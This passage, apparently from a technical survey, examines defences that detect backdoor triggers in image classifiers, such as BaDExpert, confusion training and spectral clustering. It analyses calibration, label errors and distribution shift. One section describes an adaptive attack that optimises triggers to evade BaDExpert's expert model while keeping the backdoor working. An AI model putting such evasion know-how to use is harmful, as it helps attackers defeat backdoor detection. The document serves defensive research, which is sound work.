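
Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, turn this into a guarantee. Their method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use the ranks of past scores to bound errors without assuming a particular distribution. The defender scores n clean images, chooses a maximum false positive rate α and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it, and sets the threshold so that the following fraction of the clean scores lies at or below it:

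1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The square-root term is a safety margin that accounts for having only n images. The detector then flags at most a fraction α of future clean inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of these images. The theorem applies only if α is larger than this margin. Otherwise, the method uses the highest clean score as the threshold.

With the default of 1,000 images and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3%, so the theorem can't guarantee a false positive rate of 1%. That guarantee would require more than 18,000 images.

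The bound is this loose because it covers every possible threshold at once. A defender who decides in advance to use the highest clean score can do a simpler calculation. That threshold lets through more than a fraction α of clean inputs as false alarms only if all n scores happened to fall among the lowest 1 − α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The table compares the false positive rates that the two calculations can guarantee with 95% confidence:

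| Clean images scored | Limit of the theorem | Using the highest clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.7% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 24.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.3% |

By the second calculation, 299 clean images are enough to guarantee a rate of 1%. However, a single odd clean image can push the threshold very high, and the detector will then miss many triggered inputs.

Neither calculation covers triggered inputs that the detector misses. Xian and colleagues point out that no guarantee about misses is possible without assumptions about the triggered inputs, which the defender has not seen. A detector that assigned random scores would also satisfy the theorem.

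The guarantee also depends on new clean inputs coming from the same distribution as the clean images used for calibration. It no longer holds if the cameras change, the first snow falls, or some classes become more common. An attack doesn't affect the guarantee as long as a clean input's score doesn't depend on the other traffic. This is true of Beatrix and TED++, but not of SCAn, whose scores depend on the inputs already in the buffer.

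A less obvious way to lose the guarantee is to calibrate on the same images that define normality. Xian and colleagues' score measures how far a representation lies from the mean of the clean images, relative to their covariance. Because those images were used to estimate the mean and covariance, they tend to score lower than new clean inputs, which makes the threshold too low. The researchers reduce the problem by shrinking the covariance matrix towards a simpler one until the scores of images used in the estimate and images left out of it no longer differ in a statistical test. Setting aside separate images for calibration is safer if the defender has enough images. The problem is extreme in TED++, where a calibration image that remains in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour and gets rank 1 at every layer.

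The measured false positive rates followed the chosen limits against all ten image attacks. The score pools all classes and uses no labels, yet its AUROC was at least 92% against every attack on CIFAR-10 and between 71% and 99% on GTSRB. Predicted labels are therefore not essential for a comparison with clean data, and a label-based detector should beat a pooled score like this one to justify the extra work.

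### Grouping calibration images by true class or predicted label

A defender who uses labelled clean images as a reference for what a normal 7 looks like should group them by true class. Grouping them by predicted class would put some misclassified 9s among the 7s and make the range of normal 7s too wide.

The defender should group calibration images by predicted label, because the threshold has to fit the inputs the detector will receive. At deployment, the detector compares clean inputs that the model predicts as 7 with labelled sevens, and some of those inputs are nines that the model misclassified. If the defender calibrates only by comparing real sevens with other sevens, the threshold doesn't account for these errors.

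Calibrating by true class can make the false positive rate much higher than intended. Suppose 6% of the clean inputs predicted as 7 are misclassified, as in the ten-class example with 94% clean accuracy, and the defender sets a threshold that 1% of real sevens exceed. If half of the misclassified inputs also exceed it, the false positive rate among clean inputs predicted as 7 is 0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 50%, or 3.9%. For a model with 83.5% clean accuracy, like Ma and colleagues' ImageNet model, the same calculation gives 9.1%.

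Xian and colleagues' theorem leads to the same choice. They leave the true label out of the score because the defender doesn't know it for a new input. The theorem's guarantee holds for a score based on the predicted label if the defender computes it the same way for calibration images and new inputs. If calibration uses true labels and deployment uses predictions, the two sets of scores follow different distributions and the guarantee no longer holds. Ma and colleagues' description of Beatrix doesn't specify which label they used to score the images they had set aside.

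Calibrating by predicted label keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level by raising the threshold. If 6% of the clean inputs with a given predicted label are misclassified and the defender accepts a 1% false positive rate, at most one in six of the misclassified inputs can score above the threshold. A triggered input that looks no more unusual than a typical misclassified 9 will then go undetected.

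The calibration images should also be ones the model was not trained on. A network makes very few errors on its training images, so a calibration set drawn from them would contain almost no misclassified images, whether the defender grouped it by true or predicted label.

A separate threshold for each predicted class requires far more data than a shared one. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 1% for one class takes 299 clean images that the model assigns to that class, by the calculation above. The 43 traffic sign classes in GTSRB would need 12,857 images, slightly more than its entire test set. A shared threshold needs only 299 images in total, but the guarantee covers only the average over all clean inputs. A class to which the model wrongly assigns many images could have a false positive rate several times higher.

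## Detectors that check a label against other evidence

Some training-set detectors compare an example's given label with a second estimate of what the label should be. In the digit example, a poisoned 8 is labeled 7. An estimate based on ordinary image content disagrees with that label. An estimate from a model that has learned the trigger and little else agrees with it, and disagrees with most clean labels. Detectors therefore flag disagreement in the first case and agreement in the second.

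### Nearest-neighbour checks

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that flags training examples whose labels disagree with other evidence. It targets attacks that use no trigger and aim to make a model misclassify one particular image. To have an aeroplane classified as a frog, for example, the attacker slightly alters some frog pictures so that their representations lie close to the aeroplane's. The pictures still look like frogs and keep the label "frog".

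The defence finds each training example's k nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, and flags the example if its label isn't the most common one among them. The altered frog images lie among aeroplane images, so "aeroplane" should be the most common label among their neighbours if k is more than twice the number of altered images. With k = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, the defence removed 799 of 800 altered images and 0.6% of the clean ones.

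The network that supplied these representations had learned from clean data only. It would probably place a stamped 8 near other eights, whose labels differ from the given label 7. A backdoored network may place it near real sevens or other stamped eights. Both have the given label 7, so the neighbours' labels would match the attacker's label.

### Labels that a network learns too quickly

Another check uses the training loss. For most classifiers this is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the example's given label. The loss is 0 when p is 100%, 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

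In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 data with 10% of the images poisoned. In all nine attacks they tried, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The trigger is a simple and reliable clue to the label, so a network learns it faster than it learns what a cat looks like.

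The gap closes as the network learns the clean images too, so Li and colleagues changed the training to keep the two groups apart. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near this value, while poisoned ones tend to fall below it. After 20 passes, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

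Against a patch trigger, every example the method isolated was poisoned, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet. Without the trap, the poisoned share was 26%, 89% and 21% respectively, compared with 10% for a random selection. The method still misses most poisoned images, since isolating 1% of the data can catch at most a tenth of them. Li and colleagues use the isolated examples to make the network unlearn the trigger, which doesn't require finding every poisoned image.

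### Confusion training

Early in training, a network may know the trigger better than the normal task. Confusion training, the method of Qi and colleagues, creates such a network deliberately:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on ordinary batches of suspect data together with "confusion batches", which contain clean images with random wrong labels and have more weight.
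3. Flag every training example whose given label matches the resulting network's prediction.

The wrong labels change at every update, so the network can't memorise them. They make the network misclassify clean images, but they don't weaken the link between the trigger and the label 7, because no image in the confusion batches carries the trigger. The full method repeats the second step several times. After each round it discards the examples with the highest loss, so poisoned examples make up a growing share of the remaining data. It flags examples only in classes that a separate test identifies as possible targets.

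Against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poisoned images on average, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 3.5%. Activation clustering caught none of the poisoned images in six of these attacks. Confusion training used 2,000 clean images, and its false positive rate rose to as much as 21.4% when it had only 250.

These clean images don't need labels, because Qi and colleagues use the backdoored network's predictions to choose a wrong label for each one. If a ten-class network is 94% accurate, its prediction is wrong for 6% of the images. For those images, a random choice among the other nine classes picks the true class one time in nine, so only about 0.7% of all the supposedly wrong labels would be correct. Predicted labels work well here because the images carry no trigger and the method tolerates a few errors.

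### Why a model cannot check its own prediction

None of these checks works if a defender replaces the given label with the same model's prediction. Confusion training would then flag every input, and a test that flags disagreement between the label and the prediction would flag none.

The loss doesn't become constant, but it loses its reference to a separate label. If y is the given label and f_c(x) is the probability that the model assigns to class c, then

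−ln f_y(x) becomes −ln max_c f_c(x)

This is the negative logarithm of the model's top confidence. The following made-up values illustrate the problem:

| Image | Label used | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 8, early in training | 7 (given) | 98% | 0.02 |
| Clean 7, early in training | 7 (given) | 60% | 0.51 |
| Stamped 8, at deployment | 7 (predicted) | 99.9% | 0.001 |
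| Clean 7, at deployment | 7 (predicted) | 99.9% | 0.001 |

A finished model is confident about most clean inputs, so a low loss no longer indicates a trigger. Li and colleagues found a related problem on training data. Their defence did much worse against three attacks when they isolated the examples with the highest confidence instead of the lowest loss. They suspect that the model was similarly confident about clean and poisoned examples.

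A nearest-neighbour check works little better if the neighbours also have predicted labels. The model computes its prediction from the last hidden layer, so inputs with very similar representations there usually get the same prediction. The check would mainly flag inputs near the boundary between two classes. Labelled clean images make better neighbours. However, a stamped 8 may already lie among the sevens in the last hidden layer, so TED also compares neighbours in earlier layers.

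The model and the input fully determine the predicted label, so it adds no information to them. The given label did add information because it came from a human annotator or an attacker. At deployment, the defender therefore needs another source of evidence, such as labelled clean images, altered versions of the input or another model.

BaDExpert checks the suspect model's labels using a second model derived from the suspect model, so it needs much less clean data than training an accurate model from scratch. An accurate model trained only on clean data would be an excellent check, but a defender who had one could deploy it instead of the suspect model.

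### How BaDExpert builds a second opinion

Xie and colleagues make two copies of the deployed model and fine-tune both on the same small clean reference set, by default 2,000 images for CIFAR-10:

1. For the first copy, the "backdoor expert", they change every label to the next class and train for one pass at a low learning rate. This takes only about 16 updates.
2. For the second copy, called the repaired copy here, they keep the correct labels and train for ten passes at a much higher learning rate.

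The expert typically loses about 50 percentage points of clean accuracy but almost none of its attack success rate, because the wrong labels contradict what it learned about ordinary images, while nothing in the clean set contradicts the trigger. With a learning rate ten times higher, the expert can lose both the normal task and the backdoor. The repaired copy keeps most of the normal task and loses much of the backdoor.

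BaDExpert doesn't simply flag inputs on which the expert and the deployed model agree. If the deployed model is 94% accurate and the expert 44%, both are correct, and therefore agree, on at least 38% of clean inputs. The detector uses probabilities instead. Suppose the deployed model predicts 7. Let e be the probability that the expert assigns to 7, and r the probability that the repaired copy assigns to it. The basic score is

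score = r / e

and the detector rejects inputs with a low score. A clean 7 might have r = 90% and e = 10%, which gives a score of 9. A stamped 8 might have r = 5% and e = 95%, which gives 0.05.

If r and e were accurate likelihoods of the predicted label under clean and triggered data, this ratio would be the best possible test of one against the other, by a standard result in statistics. Fine-tuned networks rarely give such accurate probabilities, so the experiments use a modified score, the smaller of

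r / (0.5e) and (1 − e) / (0.5 − r)

When r is 0.5 or more, a tiny positive number replaces the second denominator, which makes that term very large unless e is almost exactly 1. The second term helps when the expert's confidence is close to 100% but the repaired copy still gives the prediction some probability. With e = 99% and r = 40%, the first term is 0.81 and the second is 0.10, so the second term makes the input look much more suspicious.

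BaDExpert resembles confusion training, and Xie and colleagues compare the two directly:

| | Confusion training | BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|
| Label it checks | Given label of a training example | Deployed model's prediction for a new input |
| How it removes the normal task | Mislabelled clean images mixed with suspect data | Mislabelled clean images alone |
| What preserves the backdoor | Poisoned examples in the suspect data | Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate |
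| Needs the poisoned training set | Yes | No |

The last row gives the main practical difference, since the defender of a deployed model often doesn't have the training set. A defender who does have it could, in principle, use a confusion-trained network as the expert and compare its predictions with the deployed model's.

### BaDExpert's results

BaDExpert reached an average AUROC of 99.0% across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, with a low of 96.1%. Activation clustering averaged 81.1% in the same test. At a false positive rate of 1%, BaDExpert cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%, and no attack succeeded on more than 16.3% of images. On GTSRB, its average AUROC over seven attacks rounded to 100.0%.

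These attack success rates depend on a threshold that Xie and colleagues chose separately for each model to keep the false positive rate at 1%. They suggest that defenders set this threshold using the scores of the clean reference set. But both copies were trained on those images, so BaDExpert, too, needs separate calibration images to keep the false positive rate at the chosen level.

The size of the clean set matters most for subtle triggers. The table gives BaDExpert's AUROC in percent:

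| Clean images | Small patch | Faint overlaid picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9 | 72.9 |
| 200 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

The repaired copy seems to cause most of this decline. Against the overlaid picture, the expert alone kept an AUROC of about 95% as the clean set shrank, while the repaired copy alone fell below 90% with fewer than 1,000 clean images. With only a couple of hundred, a defender might do better using the expert alone.

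### An attack designed for BaDExpert

BaDExpert's expert model depends on the deployed model, and an attacker who has the deployed model can build a similar expert. Xie and colleagues tested such an attacker, who designs a new trigger for use at deployment. The attacker optimises the trigger so that the deployed model outputs the target class, the expert's confidence in that class stays low, and the trigger covers little of the image.

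BaDExpert's average AUROC against this attack was 87.0% when the model contained a patch backdoor. The average covers eight settings, which differ in how heavily the attacker weights evading the expert and keeping the trigger small:

| Weight on a small trigger | AUROC, low weight on evasion | Attack success rate | AUROC, high weight on evasion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8 | 57.6 | 93.3 | 20.8 |
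| 0.1 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8 | 89.2 | 65.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.01 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 57.2 | 94.5 |

An attacker would pick the best setting, so the average is too optimistic. In the bottom row, the attack worked on 94.5% of images while detection was only slightly better than chance. This required a more conspicuous trigger, equivalent to about 60 fully covered pixels out of 1,024, compared with nine for the original patch. That may not deter an attacker if nobody looks at the images.

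The same attack did even better on a model whose original trigger was a faint overlaid picture. The average AUROC was 57.6%, and in the attacker's best setting it was 36.4% with an attack success rate of 96.7%. This may be because the new triggers rely on ordinary image features, which the expert has forgotten, as well as on the planted backdoor.

### Inferring the source class

A defender can also check a prediction by asking which class the input came from. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, do this with what they call an "in-flight" detector. (They are a different team from the one behind *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.)

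Their detector requires an earlier audit of the model that has identified the target class and estimated the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues describe this approach as "in-flight reverse-engineering", but the reverse-engineering takes place before any input arrives. If the audit has identified 7 as the target class, the remaining steps are:

1. Add the estimated trigger to clean images of every digit except 7, and leave the clean sevens unchanged.
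2. Record the last-hidden-layer representations of all these images, and fit a probability distribution to each class.
3. When the model predicts 7 for a new input, find the distribution under which its representation is most likely.
4. Accept the prediction if that distribution belongs to the clean sevens. Otherwise, flag the input and report the other class as its source.

An 8 stamped with the real trigger should resemble the defender's own eights, stamped with the estimated trigger, more than it resembles real sevens. The estimated trigger may look quite different from the real one, but it should activate much the same features in the network's late layers. The detector can use the deployed model's representations without checking the model against itself, because the defender made the comparison images and knows their true classes.

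On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 100 clean images per class and tested three triggers: a faint chessboard pattern, a single pixel and a small white square. They poisoned either one source class or all nine. The detector caught between 94.5% and almost 100% of triggered images and raised no false alarms in any of the six attacks. It identified the correct source class for 63% to 89% of triggered images, so a system could sometimes correct the label instead of only rejecting the input. Using earlier layers barely affected the detection rate but made the detector worse at identifying the source class.

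The false positive rate appears to cover only genuine images of the target class, and the test had about 900 of them. The detector raised no false alarms on these images, but its true false positive rate on them could still be as high as about 0.3%. The reported rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag clean nines that the model misreads as sevens.

The detector did less well on PubFig, a dataset of celebrity faces, where Li and colleagues had only five clean images per class. It caught at least 98.6% of triggered images, but its false positive rate was 14.3%. With only 15 test images per class, that rate probably comes from two false alarms among 14 images, so the true rate is very uncertain.

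The comparison with STRIP is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that STRIP caught less than 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the white square, at a false positive rate of about 6%. Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.1% for STRIP against another 3 × 3 patch, on the same dataset and type of network. The two experiments must have differed in some important detail, so STRIP's poor result is only weak evidence that the in-flight detector is better.

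A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues tested only cases in which the audit had found the right target class. Some triggers are hard for an audit to reconstruct. Neural Cleanse is an audit that searches for a small trigger for each class and then tries to remove the backdoor. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, attacks still succeeded after Neural Cleanse 90.5% of the time with the overlaid picture and 81.6% of the time with WaNet's warping. If an audit misses the backdoor or identifies the wrong target class, the in-flight detector never checks the inputs that carry the trigger.

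## How wrong predictions degrade detection

The deployed model misclassifies some inputs, and those errors affect every detector that uses the predicted label. In the earlier ten-class batch of 100,000 inputs, with 94% clean accuracy and 0.1% of inputs triggered, the target group contains 599 clean images that the model misclassified as sevens and 95 stamped images, a ratio of about 6.3 to 1.

No published experiment seems to run the same backdoor detector on deployed inputs twice, once with true classes and once with predicted labels. Abad and colleagues found that papers on defences report too little about how the defences behave without an attack, which may partly explain the gap. Without such an experiment, the calculations below are derived from simple assumptions rather than measured. The closest evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs that belong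 to none of a model's classes, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit reader. Many out-of-distribution detectors use the same quantities as backdoor detectors, including Gram matrices and distances between representations.

### Clean inputs in the wrong group

If a model classifies a 9 as a 7, the 9 usually looks odd among real sevens, so a detector that searches for odd members of a class may flag it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested for this mistake in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained 396 image classifiers, most of them on data with some wrong labels, and ran 20 out-of-distribution detectors on each. They calculated separate AUROCs for telling correctly classified and misclassified clean inputs from outliers. For misclassified inputs, the median AUROC was 55% or less for 16 of the detectors and at least 60% for the other four.

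In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in a network trained on the ordinary labels of CIFAR-100. The network was 73.3% accurate, and the detector treated low confidence as suspicious. The detector's AUROC was 84.7% for separating outliers from correctly classified inputs, but only 50.6% for separating them from misclassified ones. Over all inputs it was 75.6%, the average of those two figures weighted by the network's accuracy.

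With the same two figures and a 94% accurate network, the errors would lower the overall AUROC by only two points, to 82.6%. AUROC can therefore hide the problem when a model is accurate. Suppose a backdoor detector separates triggered inputs perfectly from correctly classified ones but can't tell them from misclassified ones at all. At 94% accuracy its AUROC is 97%, but at a false positive rate of 1% it can flag only a sixth of the misclassified inputs, and therefore only a sixth of the triggered ones.

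A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, but each error may look just as suspicious to a detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found almost no correlation between a classifier's accuracy and how well a detector distinguished the classifier's errors from outliers.

Detectors that use representations may suffer less than these results suggest. Cen and colleagues found that the features of misclassified inputs were closer to those of correctly classified inputs than to those of outliers, and they attribute the overlap to how detectors compute uncertainty. The four best detectors in the other study all use representations, and one of them compares Gram matrices with the normal range for a class, much as Beatrix does. But a stamped 8 could be harder than a shoe to tell from a misread 8, since most of the stamped image is an ordinary 8.

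Whether an alarm on a misread input is a mistake depends on how the defender uses the alarm. If a car discards a speed-limit sign it has misread, it avoids acting on the wrong limit. Cen and colleagues argue that most applications should reject misclassified inputs as well as outliers. When rejecting a misclassified input counts as correct, the AUROC of their confidence-based detector rises from 75.6% to 84.9%. Alarms on misread inputs are more of a problem for a defender who investigates each alarm to find attackers.

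Some metrics don't count these alarms. Flagging a misclassified input doesn't lower clean accuracy as Xie and colleagues measure it, because the model already got that input wrong. When activation clustering stopped the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 94.1%, but the detector could have flagged every clean image misclassified as the target class without changing that number.

### Triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails

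A triggered input on which the backdoor fails does no harm, and Xie and colleagues' attack success rate never counts it as a miss.

A detection rate over all triggered inputs also counts those on which the attack failed, so it can fall when attacks succeed less often. Suppose a detector catches 99% of successful triggered inputs and flags 1% of failed ones, the same rate as for clean inputs. With an attack success rate of 95%, it catches 94.1% of all triggered inputs. With an attack success rate of 51.6%, it catches only 51.6% of them, although it still catches 99% of the successful ones.

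The 51.6% figure comes from a test in which Xie and colleagues made the trigger fainter at deployment than during training. BaDExpert reached an AUROC of 98.4% in that test. The test probably left out triggered inputs that failed, because if it had included them and they had scored like clean inputs, the AUROC could not have exceeded about 76%. Leaving them out fits the paper's stated goal, but the result doesn't show how many attempts an attacker made.

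Inputs whose trigger fails have little effect on the other groups. Even if 1% of the batch carried this faint trigger, the failures would make up only about 0.5% of each group. A source-specific attack is an exception, because all its failures come from one class and most would be placed in that class's group.

### Errors and the top spectral direction

Spectral signatures score inputs along the direction in which a group varies most, so misclassified inputs can change that direction as well as raise false alarms.

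Take the correctly classified sevens as the main population of the group. Every other subgroup j makes up a share qⱼ of the group, and its centre lies at a displacement dⱼ from the centre of the sevens. If the shares are small, the variance along a direction u of length one is roughly

σ²(u) + Σ qⱼ (dⱼ · u)²

The first term is the ordinary variation within the subgroups. Each displaced subgroup adds its share times its squared displacement along u. If ordinary variation is equal in all directions and the subgroups are displaced in perpendicular directions, the top direction points toward the subgroup with the largest product of share and squared displacement.

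Suppose all 599 errors are nines with the same displacement. There are 6.3 times as many of them as stamped images, so the top direction points to the stamped images only if their squared displacement is more than 6.3 times that of the nines. This requires a displacement more than about 2.5 times as large (√6.3). If it is only twice as large, the top direction points to the nines. The detector then ranks the misread nines as most suspicious, and the stamped images score like ordinary sevens unless their displacement is partly in the same direction as that of the nines.

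Errors spread across many classes do less harm because their variance adds up only when they shift in the same direction. If the 599 errors come equally from nine classes, each class contributes about 67, fewer than the 95 stamped images. If the nine classes also shift in perpendicular directions, no single class of errors would produce more variance than a trigger with the same displacement.

Perpendicular directions are optimistic, though. Misread inputs from all classes have something in common, since they look less like sevens than real sevens do. If the ten class centres are equally far apart, the lines from the sevens to any two other classes meet at 60 degrees. The errors then add 5/9 as much variance to their shared direction as they would if they all came from one class. The table gives the displacement the trigger needs, assuming its own direction is perpendicular to the errors:

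| Source of the 599 errors | Trigger's displacement must exceed the errors' by a factor of |
|---|---|
| One class | 2.5 |
| Nine classes, directions 60° apart | 1.9 |
| Nine classes, perpendicular directions | 0.8 |

Triggered images can differ more from the rest of their predicted class than misclassified images can. The final layer computes class scores as a linear function of the last hidden layer, so a 9 that the model classifies as a 7 must lie on the sevens' side of the boundary between the two classes. If the boundary is midway between them, misclassified nines lie at most halfway from the sevens to the nines. A trigger can also move images in directions unrelated to the difference between digits, where this limit doesn't apply.

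In most of the settings that Xia and colleagues tested, triggered inputs were further away than the nearest other class. If their distance measures behave like ordinary distance, the trigger's displacement in those settings was at least twice that of a typical error. That is enough for the trigger to determine the top direction when errors come evenly from nine classes, but not when they all come from one. In most of their CIFAR-10 settings, triggered inputs were not further away than the nearest other class, so errors may well determine the top direction there.

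Ordinary variation within a class can also mask the variation that poisoned inputs add. Tran and colleagues report singular values, which measure a class's spread along its main directions, for a class of birds before and after they added poisoned planes. The largest rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second-largest for the clean birds was 1,116, so the class had at least two strong directions without any attack. The poisoned planes probably made up at least 5% of the class. If they had made up less than 1%, as in the deployed example, variation among the birds would probably have determined the top direction, even without any misread inputs.

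### Errors and 2-means

The same kind of interference can affect activation clustering. If all 599 errors lie in one place, the formula given earlier, q(1 − q)d², implies that isolating the stamped images gives the better 2-means split only if they are about 2.4 times as far from the sevens as the errors are.

The earlier rough rule estimates when 2-means isolates a subgroup instead of halving the clean inputs. By that rule, errors from a single class form their own cluster once they lie 3.4 standard deviations from the clean group. If the errors come from nine classes in perpendicular directions, each subgroup would have to lie 9.9 standard deviations away. Scattered errors therefore tend to be split between the two halves of the clean group, while concentrated errors can look like an attack.

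Because 2-means produces only two clusters, it can also put errors and triggered inputs in the same one. A cluster with all the errors and all the triggered inputs would be 14% triggered. Rejecting that cluster would stop every successful attack in the group but would also raise 599 false alarms.

Errors in real models are often concentrated because models confuse similar classes. Suppose a model labels 10% of dogs as cats, and few images of other classes as cats. The cat group is then about 10% dogs, the same share that triggered inputs would reach if an attacker stamped just over 1% of the batch. The relative-size rule would treat the dogs as an attack. If the model also labels some cats as dogs, a similar cluster appears in the dog group. This second cluster suggests confusion rather than a backdoor, since a backdoor with one target class should produce only one. However, the absence of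 a second cluster doesn't prove an attack, because confusion can run mainly one way.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies triggers that work on models nobody has attacked, provides some evidence that clean groups can look poisoned. In activation clustering of validation images, the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets were among the highest. The paper doesn't establish that misclassified images caused this.

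Wrong predictions are not the only possible cause of false alarms. Tamang's detector raised false alarms on clean data in two CIFAR-10 runs, even though it sorted the images by given label. The flagged clusters were probably too large to consist of errors alone, and the cause is still unknown. The same method flagged none of the 4,708 clean X-rays in any run.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorMBTI*, came closest to testing activation clustering with wrong labels. They randomly changed 25% of the labels in CIFAR-10, poisoned about 10% of the images, and trained a network on the result. Against a BadNets patch, activation clustering judged 63.6% of images correctly with the wrong labels, up from 54.0% with the original ones. They conclude from several defences and types of data that wrong labels benefit detection.

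Their figures for activation clustering on images don't support this. With the original labels, the detector flagged 45% of poisoned images, and the reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 45% of clean ones. With the wrong labels, both rates were about 33%. The detector did no better than chance with either set of labels, and its accuracy rose with the wrong ones only because it flagged fewer images. The other three image attacks show the same pattern. Because the detector fails even with correct labels, the experiment can't measure how much wrong labels hurt it. The wrong labels also changed the network itself.

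### Errors in reference-class detectors

For Beatrix and TED++, a wrong prediction affects only that input's score, so it makes little difference overall whether the errors come from one class or nine. At a fixed threshold, the extra false alarms can't exceed the model's error rate, which is 6% of clean inputs in the example. Raising the threshold to avoid these alarms makes the detector miss more triggered inputs.

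SCAn is closer to the clustering methods because it keeps earlier inputs. Its statistic for a class grows roughly with the size of the smaller subgroup times the squared distance between the subgroups, so 599 misread nines produce a stronger signal than 95 stamped images unless the stamped images are about 2.5 times as far away. SCAn compares classes, so errors that affect them all equally partly cancel out, but confusion between cats and dogs affects only two of ten classes and makes those two stand out.

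### Distribution shift

Errors are most dangerous when many appear at once. Suppose snow lowers the example model's accuracy from 94% to 80%, with the errors still spread evenly. The target group now contains about 2,000 misread inputs and the same 95 stamped ones. If the errors share one direction, the trigger's displacement must be 4.6 times theirs to determine the top spectral direction, up from 2.5 times.

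New conditions can also concentrate errors in one predicted class. For example, if the model labeled most blurred images as trucks, half of its 20,000 errors might fall in the truck class. That class would then contain about 10,000 misclassified inputs and 8,000 real trucks, and a rule that flags the smaller cluster could reject the real trucks.

A threshold set in good weather produces more false positives in snow, even if the score distributions for misread and correctly classified inputs stay the same. Suppose 0.5% of correctly classified inputs and 9% of misread ones exceed the threshold. The false positive rate is then 1.0% at 94% accuracy and 2.2% at 80%, because more inputs are misread. Snow would probably change the scores of correctly classified images too, so the increase would be larger.

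Setting a new threshold from recent inputs is risky because an attacker may have sent some of them. A sudden increase in the size of one predicted-class group is a useful warning, but it could come from either an attack or a change in weather conditions. There seem to be no published tests that measure how much wrong predictions degrade label-based backdoor detectors.

### Why true-class labels can make detection worse

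Better labels could make rare attacks harder to find for detectors that search within groups.

Sorting by true class returns triggered inputs to the classes they came from. If the attacker stamps images from all nine other classes equally often, this spreads them thinly:

| Triggered share of batch | Share of target group, sorted by predicted label | Share of each other group, sorted by true class |
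|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 52.6% |

In the first row, each of the nine groups has about 11 triggered inputs among 10,000. Triggered inputs make up a share about 8.5 times smaller than in the target group, so their squared displacement has to be 8.5 times as large to add the same variance.

A successful trigger increases the displacement because it moves an 8 away from the eights and towards the sevens. Suppose the two classes are L apart, and stamped eights lie at a distance δ from the sevens, perpendicular to the line between the classes. Their squared displacement from the eights is then L² + δ². The larger displacement makes up for their smaller share only if L is more than about 2.7 times δ. In most of Xia and colleagues' settings, δ was larger than the distance to the nearest other class, so true-class labels would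 probably have hurt detection there, at least for triggered images from nearby classes.

The effect can reverse when the attack is large. If 10% of the batch is triggered, about half of the target group is triggered, and the spectral score fails at that proportion. Grouping inputs by true class would lower the triggered share to 11% in each of nine groups, which is much easier to detect.

Grouping inputs by true class still leaves outliers among the clean inputs. In the last hidden layer, a 9 that the model misclassifies as a 7 lies on the sevens' side of the decision boundary. It is more than halfway from the nines to the sevens, so it stands out more when grouped with the nines than with the sevens. For detectors that use this layer, grouping by predicted label can therefore make clean groups more uniform. In earlier layers, the misclassified 9 may still resemble other nines, so grouping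 by true class could produce the more uniform groups.

As explained earlier, a defender who had the true classes would compare them with the predictions and skip the grouping. This matters in practice because some remedies replace the prediction with a more accurate label.

### Remedies and their costs

**Low-confidence inputs.** Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so the defender can set aside low-confidence inputs. In Cen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, confidence separated correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 85.7%. If the confidence scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, setting aside the least confident 10% of correctly classified inputs also removes about 59% of errors. In the example, if the model is confident about all 95 stamped images, they would remain alongside 246 errors. The trigger's displacement would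 then have to be 1.6 times that of the errors instead of 2.5 times.

Setting aside low-confidence inputs misses some wrong predictions because, as *OpenMix* (2023) points out, networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. If the system accepts the set-aside inputs without screening, an attacker can get through with a fainter trigger that gives low confidence. It is safer to exclude these inputs only when calculating the group's mean and direction, and then score every input. This protects the direction from many errors, but misclassified inputs can still raise false alarms.

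Whitening with trusted inputs can also account for the errors if the defender sorts those inputs by predicted label. The trusted groups then contain the usual share of misread nines, so whitening reduces the variance those errors cause. Suppose errors from one class make up 5.9% of a group and lie 5 standard deviations from the rest, while triggered inputs make up 0.9% and lie 8 away. Before whitening, the variance is about 2.4 in the errors' direction and 1.6 in the trigger's. Whitening reduces the first to 1 and leaves the second at 1.6, so the trigger's direction now has the larger variance. This method doesn't require true labels, but it does require enough inputs per class to estimate a covariance. It also stops working when errors become more common in deployed inputs than in the trusted ones. If accuracy fell to 80%, the whitened variance in the errors' direction would rise to about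 2.1, again exceeding the trigger's.

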